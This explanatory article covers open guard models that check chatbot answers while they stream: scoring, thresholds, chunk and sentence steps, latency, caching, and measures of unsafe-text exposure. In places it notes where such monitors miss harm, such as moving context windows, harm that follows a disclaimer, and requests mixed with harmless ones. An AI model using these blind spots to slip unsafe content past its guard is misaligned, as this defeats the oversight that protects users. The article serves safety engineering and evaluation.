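# Checking partial answers with open guard models: exposure to unsafe text and the blocking of safe answers

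## Guard models and answers shown while they are written

A guard model is a program that classifies text from a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside the language model that writes the answers (the generator), because safety training makes harmful answers rarer but does not eliminate them. Some guards are commercial services. Others are open, meaning their makers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and run. The method comes from moderating website posts and comments, which are complete before a classifier receives them. A chatbot's answer, however, normally appears on the screen while the generator is still writing it. To stop a harmful answer in time, an operator has to act on part of it, which risks cutting off an answer that would have turned out harmless.

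### Tokens and streaming

A generator writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word and sometimes a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's prompt and the answer so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and then repeats the process. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for answers in progress and represents the answer as a sequence t1, t2, …, tn, in which each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. A safety check that runs partway through can inspect only the tokens written so far, because the rest of the answer does not exist yet.

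Streaming means sending each token to the user's screen as soon as it is generated, so the user doesn't have to wait for the full answer. In FineHarm, a data set of 29,000 prompts and answers that Li and colleagues assembled, harmful answers to harmful prompts average about 416 words. A generator that writes 30 words a second would take about fourteen seconds to finish an answer of that length. Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once instead of looking at an empty window for all of that time, and the generator does the same work either way.

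### What a guard receives and returns

Most open guards are language models trained further on labelled examples. In *Llama Guard*, a paper from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) split the input into four parts, and later guards use much the same layout. The first is the policy, a numbered list of forbidden categories with a plain description of what each includes and excludes. The second is an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, the third is the conversation, and the fourth is the required format of the verdict. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and, for the answer, "unsafe" followed by the category code for criminal planning.

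Other guard families use the same idea with different wording. *ShieldGemma* (2024), by a team at Google, puts one policy, the user's question and the chatbot's response into a template that ends by asking whether the response violates the policy, and the output must start with "Yes" or "No". *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the paper on IBM's guard, uses a similar template with a space for any risk definition the operator writes. The guard from Alibaba's Qwen team prints one line with the verdict, such as "Safety: Unsafe", and another with the category. In one example from Qwen's announcement, a user asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot declines. The guard labels the answer "Safe" and records the refusal on a further line. It uses the question only as context for judging the answer.

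The verdict looks like a word, and underneath it is a number. Being a language model, the guard computes a probability for every token that could open its reply, and two of those tokens carry the verdict. Inan and colleagues read the score directly from the probability of the first token. The formula in *ShieldGemma*, at the settings used for its main results, compares the two candidates with each other:

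score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. The full formula has two adjustable constants: a temperature, which widens or narrows the difference between the two probabilities, and a small number added to both, which pulls the score towards one half. Padhi and colleagues refine this by taking the 20 most likely first tokens and summing the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of "no" before comparing the two totals.

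The operator then sets a threshold. A score of 0.67 counts as unsafe if the threshold is 0.5 and as safe if it is 0.7. Padhi and colleagues use 0.5 as the standard value in their tests and let the operator choose the value in deployment. If a template holds only one policy, as in *ShieldGemma*, the operator runs the guard once per policy and keeps the highest score, so covering six kinds of harm takes six runs on the same text. The guard described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a coarser control, a third label called "controversial" for content that applications may reasonably treat differently. A strict mode counts this label as unsafe and a loose mode counts it as safe.

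### The main open families

Five model families appear often in research on open guards. Their sizes are given in billions (B) of parameters, the learned numbers inside a model. Models with more parameters usually need more computing per check.

| Family | Maker | First release | Sizes | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 (earlier work) | 7B at first; 1B, 8B and 12B later | Llama Guard 4, 12B, April 2025 |
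| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 (earlier work) | 2B, 9B, 27B | the 2024 models, for text |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 (earlier work) | 7B | the 2024 model |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2024 (earlier work) | 2B, 8B | Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B, April 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen team, Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | the 2025 models |

A newer version of a guard model does not always replace or improve on the older one. Llama Guard 4 classifies images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, and *Meta: Llama Guard 4 12B* on AI Viewer, a site that lists models, dates it to April 29, 2025. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates only images, so it does not replace the earlier text models. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as the direct successor of version 3.3, but it appears to be no better at detecting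 harmful content. Ollama (2026), which distributes open models for use on one's own computer, lists an aggregate safety score of 0.79 for the new version and 0.81 for the old one. The new version is far better at checking whether a text meets several instructions at once.

Qwen3Guard comes in two variants. The first generates a written verdict on a complete text, like the other families. The second gives a verdict at every token while an answer is being written. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that its makers built the second variant because existing open guards were designed only for complete responses.

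Running a guard also takes time. IBM's documentation recommends the main Granite Guardian models for uses with moderate demands on speed and cost, such as monitoring and spot checks. For tighter limits, it recommends a model with 38 million parameters that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. Recent Granite Guardian versions also have an optional thinking mode, in which the guard writes out its reasoning as well as the score. This may help a person who reviews the verdict later, but it is poorly suited to a check that has to keep pace with a generator.

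### Right and wrong verdicts

A "positive" in this field is a verdict of unsafe, whether or not the verdict is correct. Take a guard that checks 1,000 finished answers, of which 100 are unsafe (the counts are invented):

| | Verdict: unsafe | Verdict: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Safe answers | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |

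A false negative lets an unsafe answer reach the user, while a false positive, or false block, stops a harmless one. Alarming words in harmless text are a common cause of false blocks. Padhi and colleagues give the example of a question about how to smash a ball in tennis, and they generated similar harmless requests to train their guard to tell them from harmful ones.

Researchers turn the four counts into rates. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the guard catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe answers that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Many papers report a single number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71. F1 is convenient for ranking guards, but it leaves out the true negatives, so F1 alone does not show what fraction of safe answers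 a product would block.

Precision also depends on how rare unsafe answers are. When Padhi and colleagues ran early versions of their guard over about 11,000 answers to prompts from a data set on harmlessness, they flagged only 409, or 3.7%. The flags are not confirmed harms, but they give a rough idea of the proportion of unsafe answers, which is probably lower in ordinary traffic. With 37 unsafe answers in a thousand, the guard in the table would raise about 30 correct flags and 48 false ones, so most of the answers it stopped would be harmless even though its false positive rate seems low.

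Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text. Padhi and colleagues report that the 8B Granite Guardian caught 68% of unsafe texts at a setting that flagged about 10% of safe ones. The texts were complete prompts and answers pooled from public test sets.

The policy a guard is given also affects its scores. In the same comparison, the 9B ShieldGemma caught only 26% of unsafe texts, with 89% of its flags correct, while the 8B Granite Guardian caught 74%, with 78% correct. But Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma only its policy on dangerous content and gave their own guard a broad definition of harm, so some of the texts ShieldGemma missed were presumably outside the policy it was given. Low recall in such a comparison can therefore result from either a weak guard or a narrow policy.

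The division of examples into safe and unsafe also depends on human judgment. For both *ShieldGemma* and *Granite Guardian*, three people labelled each example. Padhi and colleagues report agreement scores for answers ranging from 0.67 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) to 0.88 for unethical behaviour. Some of what a benchmark counts as a guard's error is therefore disagreement among people about what is unsafe.

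### The trouble with waiting for the whole answer

A guard can also check the user's prompt before the generator starts, and Qwen recommends doing so. The answer still needs to be checked. FineHarm contains 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts, which blocking the prompts would have prevented, and 160 harmful answers to prompts with no harmful intent, which a prompt check would have let through. These counts depend on how Li and colleagues collected the data, so they show that both cases occur but not how often they occur in use.

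The simplest check on the answer is a full-response check, in which the guard gives a single verdict on the completed text. This suits the guards, since most of them were trained on complete texts, but it fits badly with streaming. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product must either hold the answer back until the verdict arrives or show tokens before anyone knows whether they are safe. In the fourteen-second example, holding the answer back leaves every user with an empty window for fourteen seconds plus the guard's running time, although nearly all of them are waiting for a harmless answer. Showing the text as it is written puts all 416 words on the screen before the guard begins. The product can still withdraw the answer, but the user may have read or copied it by then.

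A prefix check falls between the two. The operator runs the guard on the part of the answer written so far (the prefix), repeats this as the text grows, and stops the generator if the guard labels the prefix unsafe. The user can still read the answer as it streams, and a harmful answer can be stopped after a few sentences. However, the guard has to classify unfinished text.

Checking a partial answer is hard because much of a harmful answer is harmless. In FineHarm's harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences are harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. An early check may therefore cover only harmless text. The right verdict on a prefix can also be unclear. Kavumba and colleagues discuss the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that detects text that is already unsafe may pass it because it contains no instruction yet, while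 a guard that estimates where the answer is heading should give it a high score. They also point out that labelling every prefix of an unsafe answer as unsafe would not solve the problem, because openings as bare as "I" or "The" would then count as violations.

Checking partial answers can also lead a guard model to block safe ones. Under the policy of Inan and colleagues, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is acceptable only if it provides links to appropriate health resources. If a supportive reply gives the helpline only in its last sentence, the complete reply complies with the policy, but every prefix that stops before that sentence violates it if the policy is read literally.

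Training only on complete texts does not prepare a guard for either case. Operators nevertheless use such guards on partial answers, treating the text at each check as if it were finished. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the guards stop harmful answers relatively late, because they classify an answer more accurately when they have more of it.

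## How a guard checks an answer during generation

A prefix check is a loop around the generator and the guard. After each new piece of text (a step), the guard scores the prompt and the prefix, and the software then shows the new text, holds it back for the moment or stops the generator:

```
prefix = ""     # everything generated so far
held   = ""     # generated but not yet shown

while the answer is unfinished:
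    step   = next piece from the generator, given prompt + prefix
    prefix = prefix + step
    held   = held + step
    score  = guard(prompt, prefix)

    if score >= stop_threshold:
        stop the generator, discard held, exit
    else if score < release_threshold:
        show held to the user
        held = ""
    # otherwise keep holding and generate the next step
```

If the two thresholds are equal, the software never holds text beyond one check. If there is a gap between them, the operator can hold borderline text until the next step makes the verdict clearer, but then needs a rule for text still held when the answer ends. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with a single threshold and a third label, "uncertain", which an operator can treat as a reason to keep monitoring or to stop. Some systems stop only after several flags. A full-response check is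 the same loop with the whole answer as its only step.

Li and colleagues show an answer from FineHarm to a prompt with four requests: sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into someone's private email, and suggest a quick breakfast. The generator complied with all four. An ideal guard would let the sorted numbers and the poem through and stop the generator at the hacking instructions, so the user would also lose the harmless omelette recipe at the end.

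### Tokens, chunks and sentences

The size of the step determines how often the guard runs and where the text breaks off at each check. For an answer of 400 tokens:

| Step | Guard runs | Where the text breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 400 | anywhere, often in the middle of a phrase |
| Sentence of about 10 tokens | 40 | at the end of a statement |
| Chunk of 50 tokens | 8 | anywhere |
| Chunk of 200 tokens | 2 | anywhere |
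| Whole answer | 1 | at the end |

A guard that receives the whole prefix at each check has all the earlier text, however small the step between checks. After 100 tokens, it classifies the same 100 tokens whether it last ran one token ago or fifty. But a guard that runs at every token has already classified 99 shorter prefixes, and a mistake on any of them could have stopped the answer.

In the hacking passage, the answer repeats the user's request as a heading, followed by the disclaimer "I'm not recommending this, and I condemn such acts". The next sentence begins with "However" and introduces the instructions. A token-by-token guard has to return a verdict right after the word "hacking", when the answer could still turn into a refusal. A guard that checks after each sentence receives the heading, the disclaimer and the "However" sentence as complete statements. It may reasonably pass the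 disclaimer and flag the sentence after it.

Yu and colleagues chose sentences for this reason. They argue that verdicts on single tokens are unstable and often wrong, but their test results support this only weakly. On all five of their test sets, the token-level Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer safe answers than the Qwen3Guard variant made for complete texts. However, the token-level variant was trained for unfinished text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the step.

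A guard that checks after each sentence also needs a rule for where a sentence ends. Yu and colleagues split answers at punctuation marks, which gives pieces averaging about 10 tokens. These are short compared with the sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers to harmful prompts, which average about 20 words. Code or a long list with little punctuation could produce much longer pieces, and the guard would not run until each one was complete.

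Fixed chunks avoid that problem, because the software only has to count tokens. NVIDIA uses them in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three settings: the chunk size, the number of earlier tokens that the guard receives as context, and whether the user gets a chunk before or after the check. It gives these combinations:

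| Configuration | Chunk size | Context | User receives the chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | before the check |
| Low latency | 50 tokens | 20 tokens | before the check |
| Safety first | 300 tokens | 75 tokens | after the check |

NeMo Guardrails follows the loop above except that the guard does not receive the whole prefix. With the default settings, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. The 50 repeated tokens let the guard read a sentence that crosses the boundary. But the second check omits the first 150 tokens, so the guard could miss a violation that is recognisable only with them. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, NVIDIA's blog post on the same feature, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. It warns that chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay but may miss violations spread over several chunks,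 though it gives no figures for how often this happens.

### When the user sees the text

The operator also has to choose when to show each step. Showing text at once and stopping later gives the user the shortest wait. This is NVIDIA's default, but the company describes it in two ways. According to the documentation, the software collects a full chunk, sends it to the user and then runs the check. According to the blog post, the software sends each token to the user as the generator produces it, while collecting a copy for the guard. At 40 tokens a second, a chunk of 200 tokens takes five seconds to fill, so the user would wait five seconds for the first text under the first description but not under the second. In both cases, the user receives 200 unchecked tokens before the guard first runs.

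The alternative is to hold back the text from each step until the guard has cleared it. In NeMo Guardrails, the user never receives a chunk that the guard blocks, but has to wait for each chunk to fill and for the guard to check it. Holding text back protects the user only from the chunk being checked. If the guard passes one chunk and blocks the next, the first is already on the screen.

Yu and colleagues reduce the wait by running the guard and the generator in parallel. Their software puts each new sentence into a hidden "waiting buffer". Once the first sentence is complete, the guard checks it while the generator writes the second. When the guard clears the first sentence, the software shows it. The guard then checks the first two sentences together while the generator writes the third. If the guard flags a prefix, the generator stops, and the user sees neither the flagged sentence nor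 the unfinished one after it. The display runs about one sentence behind the generator. As long as the guard checks a sentence faster than the generator writes the next one, the checks in the middle of the answer cause no further delay.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers at different speeds. The answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and one run of the guard took 36 milliseconds (ms) on average. The figures are for answers that the guard did not stop:

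| Method | Delay at 20–160 tokens a second | Delay at 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Generator pauses for a check after each sentence | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Check in parallel with the next sentence | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

Pausing generation for 16 checks of 36 ms each adds 576 ms. With parallel checking at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, only the last check adds time, because a 10-token sentence takes at least 62.5 ms to write, which is longer than a check. At 320 tokens a second, a sentence takes only about 31 ms, so the generator has to wait for the guard and most sentences add about 5 ms.

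A fixed delay matters more when the generator is faster. At 20 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes eight seconds, and pausing for every check adds 7% to that time. At 320 tokens a second, the same answer takes half a second, and the pauses more than double that time.

These figures measure when the answer finishes. The first words also appear later, because the software has to wait for a complete sentence and a check. At 20 tokens a second, that takes a little over half a second, compared with a twentieth of a second if the first token is shown immediately. The replay probably also makes all three methods look faster than they would be in a live service, because it assumes an average running time for the guard on fairly short answers. In a live service, many users share the same chips and some answers are much longer.

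Parallel checking shortens the wait but does not reduce the computing. The guard still runs 16 times, and it either needs its own hardware or takes capacity from the generator. Stopping an answer early offsets some of this computing. Yu and colleagues report that their guard saved the generator an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the test set. The saving was largest on the set with the longest unsafe continuations.

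### What to do with text already shown

When a guard in NeMo Guardrails blocks a chunk, the software ends the stream and sends the application an error message with the code "content_blocked". It does not remove text already shown on the user's screen. NVIDIA leaves that to the application's developer, who can delete the text, cover it with a warning, or keep it and add an explanation.

The operator also has to decide what replaces the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues suggest a refusal, a new attempt by the same generator or a switch to another model. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on a safety monitor built into the generator, adds a clarifying question and human review, and warns that a hard stop can leave the user with a confusing fragment. A hold-back buffer makes these repairs easier, because any replacement visibly contradicts a flagged sentence that is already on the screen. If the sentence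 is still hidden, the generator can go back to the last cleared sentence and write a different continuation, and the user will notice only a pause.

### The cost of rereading

A guard that receives the whole prefix at every check processes the opening of the answer over and over. If it checks a 400-token answer every 50 tokens, it processes 50 + 100 + … + 400 = 1,800 answer tokens, compared with 400 for a single check at the end. In general, checking an answer of n tokens m times at equal intervals means processing

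n × (m + 1) / 2

answer tokens. The total grows much faster than the answer does. An 800-token answer checked every 50 tokens requires 6,800, nearly four times as many as the 400-token one. Smaller steps are also expensive. For the 400-token answer, a check after every ten-token sentence requires 8,200 tokens and a check after every token requires 80,200.

The guard also reprocesses the user's prompt and the policy at each check. If these total 500 tokens, eight checks add 4,000 tokens, more than twice the 1,800 from the answer.

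NVIDIA's context setting reduces processing by limiting how much of the earlier answer the guard receives with each new chunk. With the default settings, the guard processes 200 + 250 = 450 tokens to check a 400-token answer. With chunks of 50 tokens and a context of 20, it processes 540 tokens, compared with 1,800 if it reread the whole answer so far at each check. The number of tokens per check doesn't grow as the answer gets longer.

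Caching avoids most of the rereading without that loss. Most open guards are built on a kind of language model in which the numbers computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding 50 tokens at the end leaves the numbers for the earlier text unchanged, so the software can store them and compute only the new ones. Over eight checks, the guard then processes the prompt, the policy and each of the 400 answer tokens only once.

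Even with a cache, the guard has to repeat some work. The templates of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma place instructions after the answer, so the guard has to process those instructions again whenever the answer grows. A cache also helps little if the start of the answer text changes between checks, as it does with NVIDIA's moving window. It does not help with a model that reads text in both directions, such as ModernBERT, which Li and colleagues trained as one of their comparison guards. In such a model, a new token at the end changes the numbers computed for all the earlier tokens.

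A token-level guard does not need the closing instructions either. For the streaming variant of Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team attached two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. The model processes each new token once, and the answer classifier converts the result directly into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", so the guard does not have to write out a verdict. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team compared this variant with the ordinary one, which rechecked the whole answer so far every 32 tokens. The streaming variant's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the ordinary variant's grew much faster. An efficient cache would probably narrow the gap.

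The monitor described in *AERIC* uses no second language model. As the generator writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The monitor takes these numbers from the eighth layer from the end, condenses them to 128 and computes three weighted sums. One estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, another checks for signs of a safe or supportive answer, and the third measures drift towards an unsafe answer to that prompt. Together, the sums have only 387 trainable parameters.

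The monitor therefore needs very little compute, but it has to be fitted to each generator separately, whereas a guard that reads text can check the output of any generator. The operator also needs access to the generator's internal numbers, which companies selling access to their models over the internet normally do not provide.

### Measured delay

*AERIC* compares the delay of four methods on the same generator, Qwen3-8B. The test used 63 harmful prompts, a limit of 64 tokens per answer and a single GPU. No method was allowed to stop an answer early, so the figures measure only the time that checking adds. The monitor and the streaming Qwen guard ran at every token, while ShieldGemma and WildGuard ran every eight tokens on the text generated so far.

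| Method | Mean time per answer | Added by checking |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1,163 ms | – |
| Monitor inside the generator | 1,191 ms | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 2,088 ms | 79.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B on prefixes | 3,026 ms | 158.7% |
| WildGuard on prefixes | 3,685 ms | 216.7% |

The monitor added 27 ms to an answer that took a little over a second, which a user would not notice. The streaming Qwen guard added almost a second even though it does not reread earlier tokens, because its 4-billion-parameter model still has to process every new token.

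The larger percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The generator and the guard shared one chip, and each measured time includes the work of both. For a full 64-token answer, the generator needed about 18 ms per token and the Qwen guard added about 14 ms. On its own chip, that guard could in principle check tokens as fast as the generator produces them, and running the two in parallel would then avoid most of the 79% increase in time.

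The extra time for ShieldGemma and WildGuard also depends on how often they run. Checking every eight tokens means up to eight runs in a 64-token answer, and WildGuard's extra time works out at roughly 315 ms per run. Checking every 50 tokens would require only two runs, including one at the end. Rereading earlier text adds little time in a 64-token answer, but without a cache, each check would take longer in answers of several hundred tokens.

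## How exposure to unsafe text is defined and measured

Measuring how well prefix checks keep unsafe text from users requires knowing where each unsafe answer becomes unsafe (the onset), where the guard first flags it, and how much of the answer the user has received by then. Published studies differ in which of these they record, so their results are often hard to compare even when they test the same guard.

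### Exposure and exposure reduction

The exposure for one unsafe answer is the number of tokens the user sees from the onset onward. If an answer turns unsafe at token 101 and the display stops after token 150, the exposure is 50 tokens. If the guard stops the answer before the onset, the exposure is zero. For a whole test set:

exposure reduction = 1 − (total exposure with the guard / total exposure without it)

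In an invented example, ten answers of 400 tokens each become unsafe at token 101, and a guard checks them every 50 tokens. Without the guard, users would see 300 unsafe tokens per answer, or 3,000 in total. The guard flags seven answers at token 150 and one at token 300, and misses two.

| Answers | First flag | Unsafe tokens seen if text is shown at once | Unsafe tokens seen if each chunk is held until cleared |
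|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | token 150 | 350 | 0 |
| 1 | token 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | never | 600 | 600 |
| Total | | 1,150 | 750 |
| Exposure reduction | | 62% | 75% |

Holding each chunk back reduces exposure by another 50 tokens per flagged answer. It does not reduce exposure from the two missed answers, which account for about half of the remaining exposure in one case and 80% in the other.

The example assumes that the guard checks text instantly. If each check takes 0.3 seconds and the generator keeps writing 40 tokens a second to the screen, another 12 tokens appear before each stop. Over the eight flagged answers, that adds 96 tokens and lowers the reduction from 62% to 58%. A study that records only the token at which the guard flagged the answer therefore slightly understates the exposure in a live product.

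This formula is one way to make the idea explicit, and studies use several others. Kavumba and colleagues describe "an exposure window during which unsafe content may already have been shown", but this description is not a measure. The closest published measure is "withheld answer tokens", reported in *AERIC*. These are the answer tokens that the user would have received in an uninterrupted run but did not, because the monitor raised a flag first.

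In the example, the guard withholds 1,850 tokens if text is shown immediately, an average of 185 per answer. This equals the 3,000 unsafe tokens minus the 1,150 that users see. The two measures agree here only because every flag comes after the onset. If the guard stopped an answer at token 50, it would withhold 350 tokens, 50 of them harmless.

*AERIC* reports averages of 23.53 to 41.86 withheld tokens, depending on the generator and the set of prompts. The prompts are harmful requests without labelled answers, and a generator may refuse them. If the monitor stops a refusal, the rest of it also counts as withheld text. The figures therefore measure how much text the monitor cut off, but not how much of it was unsafe.

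Another approach counts answers instead of tokens. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor from Alibaba that reads the generator's internal numbers. Without the monitor, 16.5% of the generator's answers were harmful. Replacing every answer that the monitor flagged at any token with a standard refusal lowered that share to 2.0%, a reduction of 88%. But this method counts a flag on the last token the same as a flag on the first, although a user of a streaming product would have read nearly the whole answer by then. The guard in the example flags eight of the ten answers, so its reduction by this method is 80%.

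The formula also gives long answers more weight than short ones, because it adds up tokens across the test set. Suppose a guard stops nine answers just before their onsets, each with 100 unsafe tokens to come, and misses a tenth with 3,000. The exposure reduction is 23%, which reflects how much unsafe text gets through overall. Averaging the reductions calculated separately for each answer gives 90%, which describes the typical answer.

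### Measures of how early a guard reacts

Most studies report when the guard first flags an answer, not the amount of unsafe text. Yu and colleagues use two such measures. Detection@k is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags within the first k sentences, reported for k = 1, 2, 4 and 6. The mean first detection sentence is the average sentence position of the first flag. *AERIC* uses a similar measure based on tokens, trigger@k, which is the share of harmful prompts for which the monitor fires within the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens of the answer.

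All three measures count from the start of the answer, so they do not show how long the guard took to react to the harm. If sentences are ten tokens long, the onset in the example is at the start of the eleventh sentence, and an ideal guard that flagged all ten answers in that sentence would score 0% on detection within six sentences. Position and reaction time are nearly the same when answers are unsafe from the first line, but when answers have a long harmless opening, a high score on detection within a few sentences means that the guard flagged them before any unsafe text appeared.

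The mean also depends on how misses are counted, because a missed answer has no first flag. In the example, the eight flagged answers have a mean first detection sentence of 16.9. Counting the two misses as if the guard had flagged them at their last sentence, the fortieth, raises the mean to 21.5. If misses are left out, a guard's mean can improve when it fails to flag difficult answers that it would otherwise have caught late.

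Yu and colleagues' results suggest that they included missed answers when averaging how far into an answer the flag came. On one test set, WildGuardTest, a general-purpose model used as a guard flagged 48% of unsafe answers within six sentences, yet its mean was 18.2 sentences. The early flags can contribute only about 1.3 sentences to that mean, so the other 52% of answers must average about 32. An average that high is more likely if missed answers were counted as flagged at or near the end.

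Kavumba and colleagues compare when the guard flags an answer with when the answer becomes unsafe. They use 813 unsafe answers from a test set by the Qwen team, which labels the sentence where each answer becomes unsafe. A flag counts only once the guard has classified two tokens in a row as unsafe. It is on time if it comes by the end of the labelled sentence, and late if it comes afterwards. An answer the guard never flags counts as missed. They chose the end of the sentence as the cutoff because the opening words are often neutral, so the exact token where the answer becomes unsafe is unknown.

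These categories include misses but give little information about the amount of exposure. A flag one token late and a flag 300 tokens late fall into the same category. In the example, the labelled sentence would end at token 110, so all eight flags would be late, but seven of them would involve no exposure if the operator held back each chunk. The categories also set no limit on how early a flag may come. In 91% of the 813 answers, the labelled sentence is the first one, so the test contains few answers in which a guard has to process harmless text before it should flag anything.

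Another measure is the position of the first flag as a share of the answer's length. *PGuard* (2026), which describes another Alibaba monitor built into the generator, replays unsafe answers token by token and records where the monitor's score first crosses the threshold. Of the unsafe answers the monitor detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth.

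These figures cover only detected answers, so they leave out the unsafe answers that a monitor missed. If a monitor caught 80 of 100 unsafe answers and flagged 86.3% of those within the first tenth of the answer, it would have stopped only about 69 of the 100 that early. The figures also don't account for where the unsafe text begins, so they don't show whether an early flag was a quick reaction to unsafe text or a flag on a harmless opening.

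Shares of length are also difficult to compare across test sets. Yu and colleagues report what share of each unsafe answer their guard read before its first flag, along with the number of tokens saved by stopping there. The two figures together give a rough number of tokens read:

| Test set | Share read before first flag | Tokens saved | Tokens read (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
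| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |

The guard read about the same number of tokens on WildGuardTest and BeaverTails, but it seems almost six times as quick on WildGuardTest because the answers there are much longer. This calculation is approximate because it divides averages, but the pattern is too strong for rounding to explain. The same caution about answer length applies to Li and colleagues' main claim, that their monitor for FineHarm needs only the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average.

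### How researchers label the onset

An ordinary safety data set has one label per answer, which does not show where the harm begins. To calculate exposure, that point has to be marked in each unsafe answer. Marking by hand is slow, so most of the large data sets rely on language models for at least the first pass.

Li and colleagues first tried two ways of finding individual harmful words in FineHarm. They compared the word choices of an uncensored model with those of a safety-trained version of it, and they asked a capable language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand. They then had a language model label each sentence as harmful or benign. In the harmful sentences, they marked all the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and left out words such as "the" and "of". In harmful answers to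 harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words and 46% of the sentences are labelled harmful.

The rule is easy to apply to 29,000 answers, but it produces odd labels. If the sentence "Open the settings and change the password" appears in instructions for taking over someone's account, the rule marks "open", "settings", "change" and "password" as harmful, though none of these words is harmful elsewhere.

The sentence labels also conflicted with the labels for whole answers. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and a benign answer only if it contained none. The data set shrank from 14,064 to 12,837 harmful answers and from 29,564 to 16,245 benign ones. If this filter explains the whole loss, the language model found a harmful sentence in 45% of the answers labelled benign. Li and colleagues may have removed some answers for other reasons, but the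 loss is large enough to suggest that the two kinds of label often disagreed.

In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a security team at Ant Group reports finding substantial noise in FineHarm's word labels when it inspected them by hand. The team argues that a single token often has no stable label, because the harm depends on how words combine and on what came before. Its own test set, SingStreamBench, therefore labels prefixes. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, labels the first sentence of an answer safe or unsafe, then the first two sentences together, then the first three, and so on. It stops at the first unsafe prefix, and the onset is the start of the last sentence in that prefix.

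This method can handle a sentence that is unsafe only in context. "Repeat this until the lock opens" is harmless on its own, but after the first half of a burglary guide it may complete the instructions. A model that labels each sentence separately could label it safe.

The Ant Group team also wanted answers in which the harm comes late. They observed that most unsafe answers in existing data sets turn harmful near the start, so a guard can score well by reacting to an alarming question or to the first suspicious words. They began with existing prompts and answers, kept those whose labels three language models unanimously confirmed, and built new cases from them in six tiers:

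| Tier | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original |
| 1 | Unsafe | A refusal |
| 2 | Original | A safe opening with a safe continuation |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then unsafe text |
| 4 | Original, with background text added in front | Original unsafe answer |
| 5 | One unsafe question combined with safe ones | Safe text, then unsafe text |

A good guard flags nothing in tiers 1 and 2. In tiers 3 and 5, it has to let the opening through and then flag the answer. The larger version of SingStreamBench has 2,428 cases. People verified the labels only in the core version, which has 210 cases, so its results are more trustworthy but less precise.

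When every token is labelled, researchers can also measure timing without choosing a threshold. The report on SingProbe uses token-level AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe token receives a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike the measures above, token-level AUC penalises a guard for high scores before the onset, but it does not show when the guard would have stopped an answer, because that depends on the threshold. AUC also varies with the test set. For example, the strict 4B streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores 0.95 on FineHarm and 0.89 on the core version of SingStreamBench.

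Findings differ on how early harm usually begins. Li, Wu and colleagues used a language model, Kimi-K2, to find the first harmful word in each harmful answer. The word was at positions 0 to 9 in only 1.25% of the answers, and they concluded that harm at the very beginning is rare. This seems to contradict the test set used by Kavumba and colleagues, where the first sentence is the unsafe one in 91% of cases.

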